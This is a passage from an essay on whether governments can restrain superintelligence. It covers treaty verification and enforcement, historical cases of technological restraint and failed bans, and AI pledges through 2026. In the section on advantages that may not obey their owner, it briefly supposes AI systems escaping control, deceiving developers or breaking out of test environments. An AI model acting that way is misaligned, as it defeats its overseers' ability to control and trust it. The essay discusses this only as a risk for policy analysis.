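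Daley also warns that inspectors who learn enough about a data centre to verify its work may learn how to attack it or copy its methods. Soviet leaders objected to on-site inspections for much of the Cold War, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that the agreements of the early 1970s relied on satellites, seismographs and spying instead. The Soviet position later changed, and the nuclear arms treaty of 1991 led to hundreds of on-site inspections. But Daley adds that no method of verification can create a common interest in restraint. A country that expects its lead to last may refuse to join.

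### Research that needs few chips

Limiting computing power would not stop researchers from finding ways to train better models with less of it, so MIRI's draft also bans research that would bring superintelligence closer. Such research is much harder to observe. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a study of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers developed about half of those innovations with less computing power than eight H100s provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters of that size.

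Scher gives three reasons why a research ban might still work. Many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need enough chips to attract attention. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the frontier, and most of them would probably obey the law. He guesses that a ban would reduce the total effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls this speculative. He also lists 28 possible measures, including interviews, paid informants, sting operations and auditors inside AI companies.

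The argument from the small number of experts is weakening because AI companies are automating their own research. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of it, perhaps all, by the time any treaty takes effect. Copies of an AI researcher are easier to make and harder to find than human experts. Monitoring them would raise fewer privacy objections, but inspectors can only monitor the copies they know about. A research ban therefore becomes less reliable the longer governments wait, and MIRI's researchers say the same of their treaty as a whole.

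### Who enforces the rule, and against whom

Under MIRI's draft agreement, members would first use diplomacy, trade restrictions and sanctions. If these fail, members may sabotage a project by cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. They may also use these measures against countries that never signed. A country may leave after twelve months' notice, but it must first give up or disable its large clusters and chip-making equipment.

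Such threats could start the war the treaty is supposed to prevent, especially if the target has nuclear weapons. A government might also strike a harmless site because of bad intelligence, or use the treaty as an excuse to weaken a rival. The draft requires force to be necessary, proportionate and a last resort, and forbids members from retaliating against a legitimate strike. But a state under attack may not agree that the strike is legitimate.

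Formal enforcement between the United States and China would be weak. They are the only initial members of the draft treaty's executive council, which needs consensus to approve a challenge inspection, so each could block an inspection of its own territory. To compensate, the draft lets both countries run their own intelligence operations. In practice, compliance would depend on each country's threat to resume the race or attack if the other cheated. This arrangement is far from a world government, and it can hold only while both countries prefer joint restraint to racing.

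For smaller countries, the treaty would mean that two powers decide who may own AI chips and which research is legal, and can use force against countries that never agreed to it. Governments would also gain domestic powers to search businesses and monitor researchers. Scher and colleagues accept that authoritarian governments could abuse such powers, but argue that the present course is more dangerous, because an aligned superintelligence might leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever built. That is a good reason to prefer their treaty to an uncontrolled race, but it does not show that a treaty has to give its enforcers this much power.

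A higher limit would require less intrusion. Aguirre's proposal would ban only training runs above 10^27 operations, a thousand times MIRI's limit. Parshall estimates that a single hidden site would need about 20,000 H100s to complete such a run in two years, and would draw 32 megawatts, which satellites can readily detect. In the United States, only about fifty industrial sites use enough power to hide a site that size. Inspectors could therefore leave most businesses alone. But developers could legally train much more powerful models, which might bring them close enough to superintelligence to build it before anyone could stop them.

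## Technologies that were held back, and how

A treaty against superintelligence would require governments to give up something they have strong reasons to want. Whether that is realistic depends partly on how often people have given up such things before. Restraint means deliberately delaying, limiting or giving up a technology that somebody has a reason to build. It is hard to tell from the historical record whether anybody had such a reason, because an unbuilt weapon ends up as drawings in an archive whether nobody wanted it or many people wanted it but gave it up.

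### Two surveys of restraint

Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI governance, has gathered about 160 candidate cases of technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built. His list includes subjective ratings of how strong the restraint was and how well it would transfer to AGI, and he says that many cases need much more investigation. Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), his essay on the project, gives six kinds of cause for long delays:

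- **Nobody saw the opportunity.** Weavers worked for five thousand years before the flying shuttle appeared in 1733.
- **The law was unclear.** For centuries the English did not pursue mechanised sawmills, because many wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them.
- **Culture favoured something else.** American drivers of the early 1900s came to see petrol cars as more masculine than electric ones.
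- **A government forbade it.** Japan's Tokugawa shoguns restricted firearms for 250 years.
- **Officials fought each other.** Infighting delayed India's nuclear weapons and the first Soviet long-range missiles.
- **Earlier investments pointed elsewhere.** Hardware and funding favoured rule-based AI, which may have delayed neural networks by decades.

Only some of these technologies were deliberately held back. Nobody decided against the flying shuttle, and short range probably hurt sales of early electric cars more than their image did.

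Maas lists technologies that people considered and then dropped. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima, and nobody built it. Governments undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. In the early 1990s the American defence research agency DARPA ended a ten-year programme to build "machines that think" and moved the money to more practical computing. It seems to have done so more from disappointment with the programme than from caution.

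Why a technology was held back is sometimes open to dispute. Maas credits treaties with ending US weather control during the Vietnam War. Charlie Harrison, who studied protest movements against technology in *Efficacy of AI activism*, reports that the military stopped two days after a journalist exposed the programme. That was in 1972, five years before the treaty against hostile weather modification.

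AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* has a narrower rule for choosing cases. An actor must have been able to expect substantial value from a technology, and must have passed it up because of harms that would not fall directly on that actor. The rule leaves out a company that drops a product because it would lose money. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases that the project has investigated:

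| Technology | Who held back | Estimated value forgone |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling the planet by geoengineering | International organisations and large countries | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century |
| Nuclear power | Some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year |
| Vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers | Drug companies and ethics boards | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives during the covid-19 pandemic |

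AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) gives rough estimates of what the United States could save by using more nuclear power. The US electricity market is about 4 billion megawatt-hours a year. If a fifth of that moved from coal to nuclear power, and lighter regulation made nuclear power $20 per megawatt-hour cheaper than coal, the country would save $16 billion a year. Replacing natural gas instead would save almost nothing in direct costs.

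The same case study describes how regulation stopped new construction without a ban. American regulators kept tightening safety rules, sometimes while a plant was half built. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. France expanded nuclear power instead and gets about 70% of its electricity from it.

*What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) draws several lessons from the three cases. Social norms can hold back a valuable technology, especially when enforceable rules support them. Scientists have the most influence while a technology is young. Limiting use also slows improvement, because engineers who build fewer plants learn less. Regulators tend to be cautious, since the public blames them for accidents but gives them little credit for benefits.

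Korzekwa's main doubt is how much the actors in these cases stood to gain themselves. Earlier covid vaccines might have been worth trillions of dollars to the world, but Pfizer and Moderna would not necessarily have earned more by selling them two months sooner. He cannot say whether the actors' incentive in these cases was closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion. AI developers can charge for much of the value they create, so they have a stronger motive than most of the actors AI Impacts studied.

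### Nuclear and biological weapons

Six cases that people often cite as precedents for AI differ widely in how long restraint lasted and why:

| Case | What people gave up | How long it has held | What leaked | Other reasons to abstain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear non-proliferation | National nuclear arsenals | Since 1970, in most countries | Four countries built the bomb outside the treaty | Cost, little battlefield use, protection by allies |
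| Biological Weapons Convention | Germ weapons | Since 1975 | A large secret Soviet programme | Hard to control; nuclear weapons as a substitute |
| Montreal Protocol | CFCs, which damage the ozone layer | Since 1987 | Illegal production in the 2010s | Substitutes |
| Human cloning and heritable gene editing | Cloned or edited babies | Since the late 1990s for cloning | Three edited children | Danger to the child, embryo screening, slow benefits |
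| Asilomar | Some experiments with recombined DNA | About seven months, then safety rules | A breach of the rules in 1977 | Few |
| Geoengineering | Reflective particles in the upper atmosphere | About 50 years | Tiny private releases | Benefits spread across the world |

Many governments have wanted nuclear weapons, but fewer than Maas's count suggests. Hymans (2013), in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, counts 17 projects in which a country's leaders had clearly committed to building a bomb. All seven that began before 1970 succeeded, after about seven years on average. Of the ten that began later, three had succeeded by 2013, after an average of about 17 years. So most committed projects produced a bomb. Most countries in Maas's count gave up, but these were largely countries that had explored the idea without committing to it.

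Several of the later bomb projects failed through incompetence, so they are not examples of restraint. Iraq spent about a billion dollars in the 1980s and produced no highly enriched uranium. Hymans blames leaders who interfered with their scientists, and gives the Non-Proliferation Treaty less credit because its inspections and export bans were weak until the early 1990s.

Sweden is a better example. According to Harrison, it was capable of building nuclear weapons by the late 1950s and gave up the programme in 1968. The governing Social Democrats thought a small arsenal would deter little and might draw the country into a war, and they wanted the money for the welfare state. Public opinion had also turned against the bomb, and going ahead would have split the party. Harrison guesses that protest raised the chance of this outcome by 1 to 15 percentage points, but he spent only a few hours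 on each case, so these figures are little more than impressions. South Africa gave up more than Sweden, since it built several bombs in the 1980s and then dismantled them, though by then the threats it had feared were fading.

Outside powers helped keep other countries from building nuclear weapons. Asterisk's *The puzzle of non proliferation* describes how India's 1974 test alarmed the great powers. The United States renewed its promises to defend allies that went without the bomb, so those allies could rely on American nuclear weapons instead of their own. The Soviet Union suppressed its allies' nuclear ambitions, and exporting countries agreed on a list of nuclear goods that required international safeguards.

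Non-proliferation has limited the number of states with nuclear weapons but has not abolished the weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews studies of the late 1940s, when great powers seriously discussed avoiding an arms race. Their best-known attempt, the American Baruch Plan for international control, failed. Nine states had an estimated 12,187 warheads in January 2026, according to SIPRI (2026), a Swedish peace research institute. DW reports that more governments are again relying on nuclear weapons for their defence.

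Limiting the number of owners would reduce the danger from AI less than it does for nuclear technology. Korzekwa points out that two nuclear power plants are about twice as dangerous as one, whereas a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world. If one uncontrolled superintelligence is enough to bring about AI succession, a treaty that keeps superintelligence from 180 countries but not from the other nine would not be enough to prevent it.

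The United States gave up germ weapons in 1969, before any treaty required it. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, extended the ban to other countries. American leaders thought they were losing little, because germs act slowly, spread unpredictably and can infect the attacker's own troops, and the country already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack.

Soviet leaders signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded their biological weapons programme. Its tens of thousands of employees worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. The government blamed the deaths on tainted meat, and President Boris Yeltsin finally admitted the truth in 1992. The convention had no inspectors who might have found out sooner.

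The Soviet germ weapons programme shows how badly a ban without verification can fail. It also makes it harder to dismiss such weapons as worthless, since a great power took large risks to develop them. The United States did not restart its own offensive programme, but it did not know the scale of the Soviet cheating, so its restraint is weak evidence of how it would have responded had it known.

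### Chemicals that damage the ozone layer

Manufacturers used gases called CFCs in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, and a few large chemical firms, including DuPont, made good money selling them. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. Environmental groups publicised the danger, and the United States banned most spray cans containing CFCs in the late 1970s, before scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer in 1985. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987.

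By then the United States had strong reasons to sign. Harrison cites an estimate that implementing the protocol unilaterally would have cost the country $21 billion and yielded about $3.5 trillion in benefits, mostly from fewer skin cancer deaths. DuPont had also realised that a worldwide rule would create a market for the substitutes it was ready to make. The earlier ban on CFCs in spray cans is better evidence of restraint because the danger was still hypothetical, though spray cans were also the use of CFCs that was easiest to replace.

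Countries have largely complied with the protocol, with one serious breach. Scientists noticed that emissions of one banned gas were rising after 2012 and traced much of the increase to eastern China, where factories were using the gas to make insulating foam. Emissions fell again by 2019 after the authorities cracked down. Scientists could detect the breach from a distance because the gas collects in the air, but a secret AI training run leaves no such trace.

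Harrison sees no obvious substitute for frontier AI models, so he thinks AI companies are much less likely than DuPont to support a phase-out.

### Cloned babies, edited genes and the Asilomar pause

The birth of Dolly the sheep in 1996 showed that scientists could clone an adult mammal, and Chinese researchers announced cloned monkeys in 2018. No human clone has been confirmed. A few doctors and would-be parents wanted one, but dozens of countries banned human cloning, even without a binding world treaty. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, finds it notable that countries barely pursue human cloning or genetic modification, even though she thinks these would make them more competitive.

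Barnett and colleagues, who think people can do little more than delay powerful technologies, accept that human cloning appears to be a genuine counterexample. But they point out that cloning would take decades or centuries to give a country a meaningful advantage, and that it has been feasible for only about one human generation. This is a good reason not to rely on the case, since a cloned scientist would need some 25 years to grow up and finish a degree, while a better AI model can bring in money within weeks. Cloning was also unappealing for medical reasons, because Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts and few parents would accept such odds.

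Heritable gene editing, which makes changes to an embryo's DNA that its descendants can inherit, has already been used despite efforts to hold it back. In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited with the tool CRISPR, hoping to make them resistant to HIV. A third edited child was born later. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

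He Jiankui's creation of gene-edited babies shows that a small team can break a norm that nearly every scientist accepts. Yet the norm survived, and there is no confirmed report of anyone repeating the experiment. Part of the reason is that most couples who risk passing on a genetic disease can have their embryos screened instead. Commercial interest is still growing, and in 2025 the American start-up Preventive announced about $30 million in funding for embryo-editing research.

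Scientists paused some research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, even though they wanted the results. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues everywhere to postpone certain experiments for fear of creating new germs. The following February, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments. American funders adopted similar rules in 1976 and relaxed them as the experiments proved safer than many had feared.

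Lack of interest, high cost or an available substitute cannot explain the Asilomar pause in recombinant DNA research. But the pause lasted only a few months, and it was easier to arrange because few laboratories could do the work, their leaders knew each other, and most depended on public money. The safety rules that followed soon came under competitive pressure. In 1977 a San Francisco team racing to copy the insulin gene used a piece of DNA that the authorities had not yet approved, and had to redo the work. Asilomar is therefore a precedent for slowing research until safety rules exist, but a weak one for giving up a technology permanently.

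Biologists are now attempting a longer pause, on creating mirror life, which would consist of organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in natural ones. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that mirror bacteria might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and argued that nobody should create them without strong evidence of safety. Some of the 38 had been working towards mirror cells. The group thought such bacteria were at least ten years away, so no company yet depended on selling them. Chemists can also make useful mirror-image molecules without a living organism, which makes the pause easier to accept.

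### Geoengineering

The most discussed form of geoengineering would spray reflective particles into the stratosphere to cool the Earth. AI Impacts puts its direct cost at $1–10 billion a year, about a thousandth of the estimated benefits to the world. But no single actor would receive all those benefits, and any one actor's incentive is at most about a hundredth of them. A large country might gain around $10 billion a year over its existing climate policies, a coastal city could build dikes for the same money or less, and an oil company would risk a backlash.

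Until 2006, a taboo limited publications on solar geoengineering to one or two papers a year. The Nobel prize-winning chemist Paul Crutzen then broke the taboo, and by 2009 there were more than fifty. Opposition to outdoor experiments lasted longer. A Harvard team planned a test flight in Sweden that would have released no particles, but called it off after objections from environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents an indigenous people. In Britain, researchers cancelled another experiment in 2012, partly because several engineers had applied for a related patent.

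Without experiments, governments lack the evidence they would want before using geoengineering. Korzekwa notes that this is circular, because opponents of experiments argue that nobody has shown the method to be safe. He is not surprised that no country has used it, since it works within months or years and the worst harms of warming are still to come. He finds the lack of research harder to explain unless people have held back.

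Harrison also records cases where the restraint on geoengineering failed. In 2022 the American start-up Make Sunsets released balloons in Mexico that each carried less than 10 grams of sulphur. A British researcher carried out two secret experiments with equipment that cost less than $1,000. These were far too small to affect the climate, but nobody stopped them in time. The temptation to use geoengineering is also growing as the planet warms, and Lazard, Bissett and Dyke (2025) note that people increasingly present it as an emergency remedy.

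Universities ran both cancelled experiments, and Harrison thinks universities are more sensitive to public pressure than large companies with money already at stake. He suggests the best time to protest against AI may have been the 2010s, when he believes universities still dominated the research.

### Were these technologies ever tempting?

A sceptic can object that people gave up most of these things because they were dangerous to the user, expensive or easy to replace. Radiological weapons, which scatter radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, are a good example. Maas counts them among his cases because the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned them. But *Death Dust*, a book about these programmes, asks whether such weapons are "fundamentally inefficient, easily countered" and too costly to justify. If they are, cost and poor performance are enough to explain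 why the three governments abandoned them.

Maas replies that in hindsight it is hard to see how tempting some abandoned technologies were at the time. People remember the weapons that states built and the treaties that failed, but pay little attention to weapons that were never built. When a government drops a project because of its cost, its risks or moral doubts, later observers tend to assume that the project could never have worked and that the government would have raced to build it if it had seen a chance. Maas says that in a few cases the decision does appear to have reflected concern about risk, treaty commitments, international standing or public pressure. He concludes that the record of restraint is imperfect but better than many people expected at the time.

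This bias exists, as he says, but it doesn't show that any particular case was one of restraint. To show that, historians need evidence of what people wanted before they stopped. Breaches provide some, because the Soviet germ laboratories, the foam factories and He Jiankui's experiment each show that somebody still wanted the technology. Molecular biologists showed the same when they went back to work as soon as the rules allowed. There is no comparable evidence for Teller's giant bomb.

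The lists can also make restraint look more effective than it is, because a list of only successes cannot show how often restraint works. Jeffrey Heninger, who carried out the AI Impacts case studies, argues in *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* that existing institutions have held some technologies back for about 50 years. A reader replied that Heninger had left out the bans that failed.

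The sceptic's distinction is also less sharp than it looks, because restraint can itself make a technology unattractive. Nuclear power became too expensive for American companies largely because of regulation. Hymans observes that other states increasingly see governments seeking the bomb as paranoid and power-mad, which makes the bomb less appealing. When a company says it dropped a project because of the cost, a law or a campaign may have created that cost.

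Grace goes further, arguing that if a kind of AI would bring its creators huge net losses, they have no economic reason to build it and would do so only by mistake. Countries gave up germ weapons partly from self-interest, but on this view that hardly weakens the precedent, since developers might give up superintelligence for the same reason. However, this argument applies only to developers who believe in the danger.

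Maas himself doubts that AI resembles the technologies that were easier to hold back. Countries and companies have more easily held back on their own when a technology needed long development with an uncertain payoff and nothing to sell along the way, when one institution was in charge, or when the public disliked it. He finds these features absent or weaker in AI. Developers sell each generation of models while they train the next, so stopping means giving up income they already have.

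Heninger is more hopeful because he thinks governments can prevent innovation more easily than they can stop a finished technology from spreading. New technologies usually come from a few cities that have the right skills, capital and laws, and if regulation destroys one of these clusters, it seldom reappears elsewhere. Copying a technology is easier because the design already exists and everyone can see the benefits. If he is right, governments could stop the first superintelligence much more easily than the second.

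## Failed bans, and whether decisive advantages can be given up

Most technologies that people have held back either had a good substitute, as nuclear power did, or would have brought benefits slowly, as human cloning would have. Barnett and colleagues draw a general rule from this, that a ban can hold in such cases but will fail if adopters can quickly gain an overwhelming economic or military lead. In their view, governments may be able to delay a technology that offers such a lead, or regulate its use, but cannot give it up.

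They expect any ban on AI to fail, because machines could in principle do every task and a country that refused to use them would soon fall far behind. If they are right, the phase-out of CFCs and the ban on human cloning give little reason to expect restraint on superintelligence.

As evidence, they cite four failed attempts to restrict technology: Catholic monarchies' censorship of the printing press, Britain's ban on exporting machinery, American limits on encryption in the 1990s, and international efforts to limit nuclear weapons.

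### Bans on other people's use

Governments restricted presses, machinery and encryption without trying to give them up. Catholic rulers used presses themselves and licensed printers to keep heresy out of print. The nearest thing to a real ban came in January 1535, when Francis I of France forbade all printing after Protestants put up posters attacking the Mass, but he backed down within weeks.

Barnett and colleagues count censorship as a failure because Protestantism kept growing. It did grow in much of northern Europe, but in Spain the Inquisition combined censorship with arrests and executions, and had destroyed the small Protestant groups by the 1560s. The Ottoman Empire is a harder case for their rule. Muslims there printed almost nothing in Arabic script until the 1720s, nearly three centuries after Gutenberg, although historians disagree about whether the sultans banned printing or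 few people wanted it.

Britain's ban on exporting machinery began before the early nineteenth century, the date Barnett and colleagues give. Jeremy (1973), in *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States*, counts ten major laws between 1695 and 1799 against the export of machines or the emigration of skilled workers. Parliament lifted the ban on emigration in 1824 and the ban on exporting machines in 1843. It had wanted to keep the machines for British mills, so the laws were an attempt at monopoly rather than restraint.

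Some of the technology left Britain in people's memories. Samuel Slater, an overseer in an English cotton mill, memorised the details of Richard Arkwright's water-powered spinning frame and sailed to America posing as a farmer. According to the National Park Service's *Early American Manufacturing*, he started the first permanent American cotton spinning mill in December 1790. That was 21 years after Arkwright patented the frame in 1769. The ban caused only part of that delay. Jeremy also points to market forces and technical constraints, and a smuggled machine was of little use without a mechanic who understood it. For example, a spinning mule was shipped to Philadelphia in 1783, but the man who tried to assemble it could not.

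By the 1840s the ban worked more like a tax. In an 1841 parliamentary debate, recorded in Hansard's *Exportation of machinery*, a member quoted machine-makers who said that smugglers charged a premium of about 25% to take the machinery for a whole cotton mill abroad. One exporter had shipped 500 cutters for finishing woollen cloth as chaff cutters. Another, who was refused a licence, told officials that his machine would leave the country within 24 hours anyway.

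The machine-makers wanted repeal and had reason to exaggerate, but customs officers agreed with them. Hansard for February 1825 records the officers' evidence that they could hardly tell banned machines from permitted ones. In the repeal debate, reported in Hansard's *House Of Commons* for August 1843, the bill's sponsor called the law "nugatory", or useless, "in practice". Officers did not open every outgoing parcel, smugglers sent machines abroad in pieces, and the list of banned goods covered old designs but left out valuable new ones. He said foreign manufacturers had once paid 50% more than British ones for their machines, but 20–30% more once Belgium had its own machine-makers. Jeremy (1977), in *Damming the Flood*, also concludes that officials became less and less able to enforce the policy, despite great ingenuity.

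The American limits on encryption were narrower than Barnett and colleagues imply. They write that the government prosecuted developers. Prosecutors investigated the best-known target, Phil Zimmermann, who released the encryption program PGP in 1991, for three years, but dropped the case in 1996 without charging him. The Clipper Chip, announced in 1993, would have let the authorities decrypt phone calls, but it was officially voluntary, hardly anyone wanted it, and it was abandoned within a few years. Export controls lasted until 2000, when the government relaxed most of them. Under those controls, American companies sold weakened software abroad, and in 1995 a French researcher broke one of its keys in eight days. Americans could legally use strong encryption at home throughout.

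All three cases show how hard it is to keep a useful technology from outsiders who want it and never agreed to go without it. This is a serious warning for anyone relying on export controls, or on a treaty that leaves out capable countries. The cases are much weaker evidence that a ban would fail among rivals who agree to give up the same technology and inspect each other.

### Nuclear weapons and the meaning of "decisive"

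Nuclear weapons are Barnett and colleagues' best example, because no other weapon is nearly as destructive and no great power has given them up. But most governments that considered building them did not. Nine states have them now, about a quarter of the 31–38 programmes in Maas's count. Ten of the 17 committed projects succeeded, but that count leaves out every government that held back before committing, and holding back is the behaviour in question.

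Defenders of the rule can answer that West Germany and Japan had American protection as a substitute for nuclear weapons. This is a good explanation of why they abstained, but the United States promised that protection partly to keep its allies from building bombs. If governments can create substitutes, they can also change whether a ban will hold.

Defenders could also say that the bomb was not decisive. The United States lost in Vietnam, the Soviet Union withdrew from Afghanistan, and Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from nuclear-armed Britain in 1982. Germany and Japan grew rich without the bomb. But this reply removes the rule's best example, because the spread of nuclear weapons can't show what happens to technologies that give an overwhelming advantage unless the weapons give one themselves. And if they do, many states that could have built them gave up that advantage.

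A better fit for the record would be the narrower rule that states find the bomb very hard to give up when they face a nuclear-armed enemy and have no ally they trust. Pakistan, for example, built one after India's test in 1974. That is discouraging for efforts to restrain AI, since the United States and China see each other as their main rival and neither has a stronger ally to protect it.

It is also hard to tell whether an advantage is decisive before the outcome is known. In 1825, after decades of mechanised spinning, the British minister William Huskisson still hoped an inquiry would show how much of the country's industrial lead came from machinery and how much from "other causes". The sponsor of repeal in 1843 estimated that free export of machinery would change the cost of foreign manufacturers' finished goods by half a percent at most. If he was right, the ban protected very little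 by then.

Unfinished weapons raise the same problem. In *The history, epistemology and strategy of technological restraint*, Maas attributes American decisions against nuclear-powered cruise missiles and several space-based missile defences to concern about risks and to treaty commitments. A shield that stopped every Soviet missile would have given the United States a decisive advantage. Officials had to decide without knowing whether it would work, though a sceptic can say that it never would have. Some of these decisions were also less final than they looked. The United States cancelled its nuclear-powered cruise missile in 1964, and Russia announced one in 2018.

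If people call a technology decisive only after states have rushed to acquire it, the rule that decisive advantages can't be given up is true by definition and predicts nothing. To test it, historians would have to rate each technology's expected advantage from documents written before anyone decided whether to build it.

### Guns in Tokugawa Japan

Japanese historians reject the popular claim that Tokugawa Japan almost entirely gave up guns, according to Enomoto (2018), *Giving Up the Gun?* The claim comes from Noel Perrin, an American professor of English, who argued in 1979 that this happened after 1637. Maas lists the case as a 250-year ban on firearms, which would be a direct counterexample to the view that decisive advantages can't be given up. But Enomoto reports that villagers kept guns to hunt and to protect their crops. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, they owned more than 1,000,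 while the warrior class had only 200. In the villages of Shiiba mountain, 955 households had 436 guns in 1745, and the number of guns rose to 586 by 1836.

Enomoto argues that the weapons rules were mainly about who could carry swords, which marked a man as a warrior. Villagers and their lords also informally understood that neither would fire on the other. Protesters brought guns to uprisings but used them to signal to each other. People kept their guns but limited how they used them.

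Japan did stop improving its guns. The shogunate controlled whom gunsmiths could sell to, and output in the city of Sakai fell from 3,883 guns in 1653 to about 500 a year or fewer by 1700. The Japanese knew of flintlocks by 1643 but kept using the older matchlocks. Historians disagree about the cause. *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)* (lupusyonderboy, 2021) quotes Alexander Astroth, who holds that the shogunate deliberately ended gunmaking and innovation, and that peace does not explain the change. *Tools and regalia* (Galindo García, 2026) describes how guns took on new roles, from everyday tools to ceremonial objects.

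Whichever explanation is right, Japan had almost no wars for more than two centuries, so better guns gave their owners little advantage. American warships ended that security in 1853, and within about fifteen years two domains with modern rifles had helped to overthrow the shogunate. The advantage a weapon gives therefore depends on whether its owner has armed rivals, and governments can affect that. A worldwide agreement on AI would leave no outside power to arrive with better technology, but it would have to hold without a central government like the shogunate to enforce it.

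### Features that make restraint easier

Bans may also fail because a technology is easy to copy and hide, whatever advantage it gives. Writers on restraint often name five features that help:

| Feature | Presses, textile machines and encryption | Nuclear weapons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few producers | No | Yes | Yes, for now |
| Visible facilities | No | Mostly | For large training runs |
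| No profitable uses along the way | No | Mostly | No |
| Public aversion | Only in some groups | Yes | Partly |
| Feared harm to the user | Little | Yes, from retaliation | Disputed |

Presses, textile machines and encryption lacked nearly all these features and spread widely. Nuclear weapons have most of them and spread to only a few states, though they gave the largest military advantage of the four. In this small set, ease of copying predicts the outcome better than the size of the advantage does.

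Four cases cannot settle which explanation is right. If a third of all bans on decisive technologies succeeded, four bans chosen at random would still all fail about one time in five. Barnett and colleagues did not choose theirs at random, because they were looking for failures. Maas has about 160 candidates, but he was looking for restraint. Nobody has a list of all the technologies that governments once thought decisive and what became of each. The failed bans support the modest conclusion that one government can seldom keep a cheap and portable technology from determined outsiders, but not a general rule about what humanity can agree to give up.

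Frontier AI still has few producers, and inspectors could find its largest training runs, though they might miss research on small clusters. But a finished model is a file that a thief can copy as easily as people once copied the encryption program PGP. An agreement would therefore have to prevent the training of dangerous models, since it could do little to recall them afterwards.

The biggest obstacle to restraining AI is that it is profitable during development. Developers already sell each generation of AI, whereas a half-built bomb earns nothing. Public opinion is slightly more favorable to restraint. Polls show that most Americans want slower development, but many people who worry about superintelligence still like the AI products they use. Nuclear weapons have rarely had that kind of consumer appeal.

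Maas had similar doubts in 2022, a few months before the release of ChatGPT. He thought AI lacked many of the features that had made coordinated weapons bans possible, and that there was no historical "blueprint" for a reliable policy. The commercial uses he was concerned about have become a much more serious concern since then. Even so, he thought law could influence how policymakers see AI, or redirect investment in the hardware it depends on.

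Counting features can mislead, because one may matter more than all the others combined. American utilities sold nuclear electricity at a profit, but regulation still nearly stopped new construction. For superintelligence, the most important feature may be the fear that it will harm whoever builds it.

### An advantage that may not obey its owner

Barnett and colleagues' rule concerns technologies that benefit those who adopt them. People choose a bomb's targets, and mill owners who installed Arkwright's spinning frame still ran their mills. A superintelligence that escaped control would take power from its owner as well as from everyone else. A government that expected this would not be giving up a decisive advantage by choosing not to build one, so the rule would give it no reason to build.

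There is a tension in the argument that AI succession is inevitable because rivals cannot agree to stop. It assumes that rivals build superintelligence because it gives its owner an advantage, but also that the owner then loses control of it. Both can be true only if developers wrongly expect to stay in control, if they profit for a while before losing it, or if some of them do not mind losing it. If the danger became obvious to everyone early enough, most developers would lose their motive to race.

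There are good reasons to doubt that the danger will become obvious in time. Suppose developers will lose control of one of the next ten generations of models, with each equally likely. The first generation then carries a 10% risk. If nine generations pass safely, developers are certain to lose control of the tenth, even though their safety record looks better than ever. Each generation also makes money, so developers receive income along with the evidence that encourages them to continue.

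States have also pursued weapons before despite the danger to themselves. Soviet leaders expanded their germ weapons programme even though germs can infect the side that releases them, and every nuclear power accepts some risk of accident or retaliation. A government might likewise risk losing control of AI if it thought a rival was about to win, and frightened leaders may not calculate that risk carefully.

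However, AI systems may misbehave in smaller ways before any of them can seize power. If a model deceived its developers or broke out of a test environment, governments would have a concrete reason to fear AI, which they never had with spinning frames. Such incidents would be most persuasive if they involved the most advanced developer's own systems, because that developer has the most to gain by continuing and could not blame a careless rival.

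This fear gives much less protection if people lose power gradually through market competition. A bank that lets AI approve its loans keeps the savings, while everyone shares any loss of human control over the economy. No single approval system threatens the bank that buys it. A bank deciding whether to automate one more department therefore lacks the self-interested reason to hold back that a government may have when deciding whether to build superintelligence.

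## Attempts so far to slow AI by agreement

Earlier technologies are imperfect guides to AI, so attempts to slow AI itself are more direct evidence of whether humanity can agree to stop. These attempts began in 2023, and by December 2026 none had produced a binding limit on the pace of AI development, though by then the heads of the leading companies were among those asking for a slowdown.

### Letters and pledges, 2023–25

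In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, published an open letter calling on every lab to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, but no leading lab paused. One signatory, Elon Musk, announced his AI company, xAI, four months later.

The companies preferred to make their own promises. In July 2023 seven American firms told the White House that they would test their models for dangers before release, but they promised nothing about the pace of development. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, one of them Chinese, went further and promised to define an intolerable level of risk and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. However, each company set its own thresholds and judged its own compliance. In 2025 sixty British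 parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments by releasing a model weeks before publishing its safety details. Google said it was keeping the commitments.

In 2023, Anthropic promised not to train more capable models until it had adequate safeguards for them. It dropped that promise in February 2026, and its co-founder Jared Kaplan told *Time* that it made little sense for the company to bind itself alone while competitors sped ahead.

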